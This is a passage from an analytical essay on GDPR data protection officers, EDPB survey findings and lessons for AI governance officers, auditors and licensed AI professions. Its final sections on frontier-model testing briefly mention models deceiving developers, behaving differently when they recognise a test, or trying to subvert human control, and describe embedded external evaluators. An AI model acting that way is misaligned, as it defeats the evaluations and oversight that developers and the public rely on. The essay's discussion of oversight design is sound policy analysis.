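They also disagree about vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan think it makes a good privacy officer valuable, while Waldman thinks it lets the company choose the cheapest reading. Several of the privacy officers in the 2020 article wanted clearer rules. One said that with specific requirements they could tell the executives, "look, we have to do this." Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the company fears its regulator. A vague duty is frightening if the regulator may act on it at any time, but convenient if it almost never does. Bamberger and Mulligan saw the FTC as an activist regulator, while Waldman saw one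 that settled about ten privacy cases a year, often on terms that the companies had helped to write.

### What employers and DPOs told the regulators

Neither project was mainly about DPOs under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national regulators have coordinated since 2018, published a much larger study of them, *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In 2023, 25 authorities investigated whether organisations were giving DPOs the position that the law requires. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from DPOs.

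Employers gave a rosier picture than DPOs did. The figures below are averages of the national results.

| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO's tasks are set out in writing | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The DPO takes part in data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |

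Most authorities questioned either organisations or DPOs, not both, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. Fear of the regulator probably also affected the answers, since respondents claimed better compliance in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys.

On average, 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient where authorities surveyed private companies, compared with 66% where they surveyed public bodies. Public-sector DPOs were about half as likely to have a budget (27% against 57%). Nearly all public bodies must have a DPO, so these figures suggest that requiring organisations to appoint one does not ensure that they fund the post. In the median country, fewer than half of DPOs worked full time and about a third served more than one organisation.

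Employers do not always obey the GDPR's ban on instructing DPOs. In the median country, 14% of respondents said that their DPO received instructions on how to do the job, and in eight countries it was above 20%. Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, ranging from 0% to 4.35% by country. But employers supplied most of the answers, and few employers would tell a regulator that they had broken the law in this way. On average, 17% of respondents said that nobody expected the DPO to report to top management.

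Many DPOs also had tasks that conflict with the role. In the median country, 33% of respondents said that the DPO drafted or carried out impact assessments, which the controller is supposed to do and the DPO is supposed to check. Another 17% said that the DPO took part in decisions about how to use personal data, which may fail the Court of Justice's test in the X-FAB case.

Ten authorities found their national results broadly satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The results give some support to both sides of the academic argument. Senior, well-funded DPOs with access to the board do exist, but a large minority of DPOs lack one or more of those advantages. In the median country, 54% of respondents said that the organisation followed the DPO's opinions "very well" and another 36% chose "good". That could mean that DPOs have influence, or that they have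 learned which opinions to keep to themselves, as Waldman would expect.

### Breaches, complaints and fines

None of this research isolates the effect of having a DPO. Bamberger and Mulligan, and separately Waldman, studied how companies work, and the regulators asked about the DPO's position. None of them compared otherwise similar organisations with and without a DPO to see which had fewer breaches, complaints or fines.

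Simply comparing organisations that have a DPO with those that don't would be misleading, because the GDPR requires private organisations with riskier processing to appoint one. These organisations could suffer more breaches than others even if every DPO did excellent work. Reported breaches are also a poor measure because a competent DPO recognises incidents that the law requires the organisation to report, and may therefore increase the count. Complaints may rise too, if a visible DPO makes people more aware of their rights.

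Fines depend on whom the regulator chooses to investigate, and authorities in some countries cannot fine public bodies. According to the EDPB, the Dutch authority has also treated a DPO's poor position as an aggravating circumstance when setting fines for other breaches. If companies with weak DPOs were found to pay higher fines, the difference would therefore reflect the regulator's policy as well as the DPO's effect.

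Germany may soon offer a better test. If the repeal of its national DPO requirements takes effect in January 2028, firms that needed a DPO only because of their headcount will be free to drop the post. Researchers could compare those firms with firms that the GDPR still requires to have a DPO, before and after the change. The comparison should include every firm that is no longer required to have a DPO, whether or not it keeps one, because firms that keep one voluntarily may be more careful already. The results would apply mainly to firms whose use of data is fairly routine, and much less to the large data companies that Waldman studied.

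## What follows for AI governance officers and AI auditors

There is no firm evidence that DPOs reduce breaches or complaints, so the case for copying the role rests on argument and on what companies already do. The privacy precedent fits AI governance officers much better than AI auditors. An AI governance officer works inside an organisation and makes sure its AI systems meet legal and internal rules. An AI auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the result.

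### The IAPP's argument

*The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, which the IAPP published while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that rules have no effect until skilled people apply them. Demand for those people jumps once a law requires organisations to designate someone, and if training starts only then, the shortage lasts for years. An established profession also spreads good practice faster than regulators can enforce it. The IAPP therefore wants training and recognised credentials in place before the laws take effect.

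AI governance clearly needs skilled people. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found that public bodies generally had well-established governance only where the law required it, as with data protection. Only one interviewee could identify an AI governance body with formal authority. But officers also need time, money and a chance to be heard. Many of the public-sector DPOs in the EDPB's survey had the legal title but no budget, a problem that passing an exam would not have solved.

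The IAPP recalls that "nothing prepared us for the exponential growth" in demand that followed the legal duty to appoint a DPO. DPO registrations support this better than the IAPP's membership, which was growing almost as fast before the GDPR. A larger problem is that the prediction of similar growth in AI governance depends on a law that names an officer, and the AI Act does not. The IAPP expected employers to need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals "in short order", but gave no source. So far, many employers have added the work to existing jobs. A later article on the IAPP's site, citing its 2025–26 salary survey, reports that 68% of privacy professionals have AI governance duties.

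The warning about late training has some support. The law firm Ropes & Gray recalls that companies made people from IT, legal and compliance their DPO, often on top of their existing jobs, and expects some people to be given responsibility for AI because nobody else wants it. A larger pool of trained candidates might have helped, though a company that gives the job to a reluctant lawyer may just want to avoid paying another salary. Early training also goes out of date, particularly when legislators are still changing the rules.

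The claim that professions spread good practice has the best evidence, since the leading privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied did learn from one another. But a network spreads whatever its members do, and sincere professionals also wrote the empty forms that Waldman found. The IAPP cites the codes of conduct in medicine and law as models. Those codes have force because a regulator can stop a doctor from practising, whereas the IAPP can only withdraw a certificate.

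The IAPP also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, which is a good reason to give less weight to its unsourced numbers, but not to dismiss its reasoning.

### The charge of compliance theatre

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts "compliance theatre" first in a list of eight governance traps and defines it as substituting process for outcome. A related trap is counting policies written and training delivered instead of results. The paper's remedy is to specify the outcome, measure it and keep the rule in proportion to the measured risk.

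Two articles published by the IAPP itself make similar complaints, though both argue for better AI governance work rather than less of it. *No new acronyms required* calls for impact assessments that "aren't checkbox theater". *Beyond compliance* criticises organisations that document an AI system's risks once and don't update the document as the system changes.

A workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) suggests how the problem could start. Practitioners sorted 14 strategies for meeting AI rules by impact and effort. They considered it valuable and fairly easy to provide human oversight and to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. They placed technical documentation, data governance and risk management in the high-effort, low-impact category, labelled "Money Pit". An AI governance officer would spend much of the week asking engineers for these things. One workshop cannot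 show how common this attitude is, but engineers who share it will fill in the officer's forms quickly and badly. The study recommends explaining who benefits from each requirement.

### What the law requires of organisations that use AI

The AI Act has no counterpart to the DPO. The European Federation of Data Protection Officers' *AI Officer and DPO* (2026) describes the AI governance officer as an internal function without statutory protection. A company can create the post, rewrite its duties or abolish it as it likes.

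The act places its duties on organisations instead. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If the system is high-risk, as many hiring and credit-scoring tools are, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, such as a recruiter who can overrule a ranking of applicants. That job is much narrower than the DPO's, and Article 26 does not forbid the employer from instructing or penalising the person who does it.

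Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27(5) of the act as adopted in 2024 is about a template questionnaire, though EFDPO claims that it obliges these deployers to involve the DPO. Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, expects the act to expand the responsibilities of directors, board secretaries, compliance officers and in-house lawyers, so the work may be spread across several existing posts.

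None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which unlike the GDPR part is already law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for American federal agencies, told them in March 2024 to designate chief AI officers and kept the requirement in its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. These officers promote their agency's use of AI and manage its risks. They can waive a minimum safeguard for a particular high-impact system if they justify the waiver in writing. They therefore have decision-making authority that a DPO does not have, but they lack a DPO's protection from instructions about how to do the job.

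EFDPO warns companies against this combination. It separates the "AI evangelist", who drives adoption, from the governance officer, who checks that the organisation uses AI lawfully, and argues that one person cannot do both jobs well. The advantage of the American arrangement is that the person who runs the programme can stop a project without having to persuade anyone else. The risk is that the same person is also accountable for how much AI the agency uses.

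### A DPO who takes on AI

EFDPO considers the DPO the natural candidate for the governance job. It has an interest in saying so because it represents DPOs, but its reasons are sensible: a DPO already has access to senior management, knows where the organisation's data go and understands impact assessments. Many corporate legal teams have prepared for the AI Act by reusing their GDPR processes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025). The law firm CMS agrees that the two jobs share skills, but warns that privacy staff are already busy and may not understand the algorithms.

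Whether the combination is lawful depends on what the DPO gets to decide. Suppose an insurer wants to use a model to rank job applicants and asks its DPO to run the AI programme.

If the DPO is an adviser, the head of human resources chooses the system and decides what to use it for. The DPO keeps a list of the company's AI systems, trains staff and comments on the impact assessment. The DPO warns the board that the supplier has not shown how the model treats older applicants, but the board can go ahead anyway. This arrangement should pass the test from the X-FAB case, because the DPO has not determined why or how the company uses applicants' data.

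If the DPO were the decision-maker, they would have a budget and a target for the number of departments using AI. They would pick the supplier, decide to train the model on five years of old applications and approve the launch. These are decisions about the purposes and means of processing personal data, and the DPO would later have to check them. A rejected applicant who complained to the DPO would be complaining to the person responsible, so the insurer would need a second person to check the decisions and handle complaints.

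A power of approval falls somewhere between monitoring compliance and deciding how data is processed. A DPO who refuses to approve an unlawful system is arguably still monitoring compliance, but one who approves it on condition that the company drops some data and keeps other data has begun to shape how the processing is done. It is safer for a manager to make the formal decision and record the DPO's objections.

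Article 38 of the GDPR protects DPOs only for their data protection work. If an insurer punished its DPO for objecting to a model that predicts storm damage from weather records, the GDPR would probably not protect the DPO, because the model uses no personal data.

### Why a certificate does not make an auditor independent

A certificate such as the IAPP's AIGP is evidence of what a person knew on the day of the exam, not of their independence as an auditor. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, who can end the contract, whether the auditor has also sold the company advice, and who controls publication of the findings. Someone with an AIGP could work for a developer in May and audit it in June, and that audit would hardly be independent.

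*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes three degrees of independence. A company can assess itself (first-party), hire an assessor (second-party) or be assessed by someone who has no contract with it (third-party). The paper draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, conducted between November 2024 and February 2025, including representatives of the IAPP, audit firms and bodies that train auditors.

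The interviewees broadly agreed that the work needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three. They disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many proposed their own organisation. Some doubted that experienced people would bother with a certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that holding one could then become a sign of inexperience. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified auditors who break professional norms, and the paper concludes that any scheme will need a way to punish malpractice.

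Auditors also need a worthwhile standard to audit against. CMS recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, to ensure trustworthy systems. Several interviewees were unimpressed with it because it often requires only that a process exist. One said a company could comply "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

New York City's Local Law 144 has the opposite problem. It requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a precise measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. But the ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random from a large pool would score close to a perfect 1. Some interviewees still thought the law was useful for making audits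 normal.

Fifteen interviews is a small sample, and most of the interviewees had a commercial or professional stake in the answers. Their criticism of the standards is more persuasive because they would profit from auditing against those standards.

Britain is trying to build the profession without requiring a licence. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) favoured certifying or registering individual professionals, and considered it too early to accredit firms while the standards were unsettled. It proposed a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads on professionalisation in the consortium, which took shape in 2026. BCS has relevant experience, though like the IAPP it sells membership and qualifications. A voluntary code would also do little about malpractice, because an auditor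 who lost the certificate could keep working.

### A licensed profession

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a much stronger model. The law would require an "AI Architect" to sign off certain AI systems during development and deployment. A regulatory body would set the qualifications and conduct rules, and could have an architect struck off the register. People harmed by an architect's negligence could sue, and compulsory insurance would help compensate them.

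The architect's professional duties would override the employer's instructions, as an in-house solicitor's do, and the employer could not lawfully dismiss an architect for carrying out those duties. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest starting with government procurement, so that companies would need an architect in order to sell AI to the state.

This would give the architect the veto that a DPO lacks. It would also reverse the GDPR's approach to liability, which holds the organisation responsible for breaches rather than the DPO. Personal liability is fairer for someone who can refuse to sign, but it could make architects refuse too often, or make insurance so expensive that few people take the job. The ban on dismissal may also offer only limited protection. Like the GDPR's ban, it would cover only dismissal for doing the job, so an employer might still remove an architect by closing the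 post in a restructuring.

The proposal's main weakness is that a disciplinary tribunal has to know what a competent professional would have done. Doctors and civil engineers can usually agree on this, but Groves and colleagues found no such agreement among people who assess AI. Licensing might therefore work sooner for familiar tools, such as those that score loan applications, than for the most advanced models.

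### Testing frontier models

The analogy with privacy is weakest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A privacy officer can learn a great deal from contracts, records and data flows, because the main question is what the company has decided to do with the data. But a developer can document every decision about a model and still not know what the model will do, so somebody has to run experiments on it.

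A privacy professional's technical knowledge may be enough for a company that buys a chatbot, but testing whether a model can deceive its developers takes different skills. A contributor to the IAPP's site argues in *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance* that AI governance is "not too different" from privacy, but also admits to having looked up many of the technical terms. Even specialists have to retrain, since one practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating autonomous systems were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

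Testing also requires deep access. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. METR still warned that its main measurement depended heavily on its own judgement. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

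Even a good test of the finished model may come too late to prevent harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception and would do the work of embedded evaluators, concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

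### Outside assessors with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

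OpenAI's version is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

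Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but few people can do this work, and many of them will know one another. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the assessors itself and guaranteeing their access by law.

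These assessors' legal position is almost the reverse of a DPO's. They have an outside employer and a right to publish, but their access depends on the company's consent. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public. A DPO in the same position could complain to the board or consult the regulator, but the GDPR binds DPOs to confidentiality.
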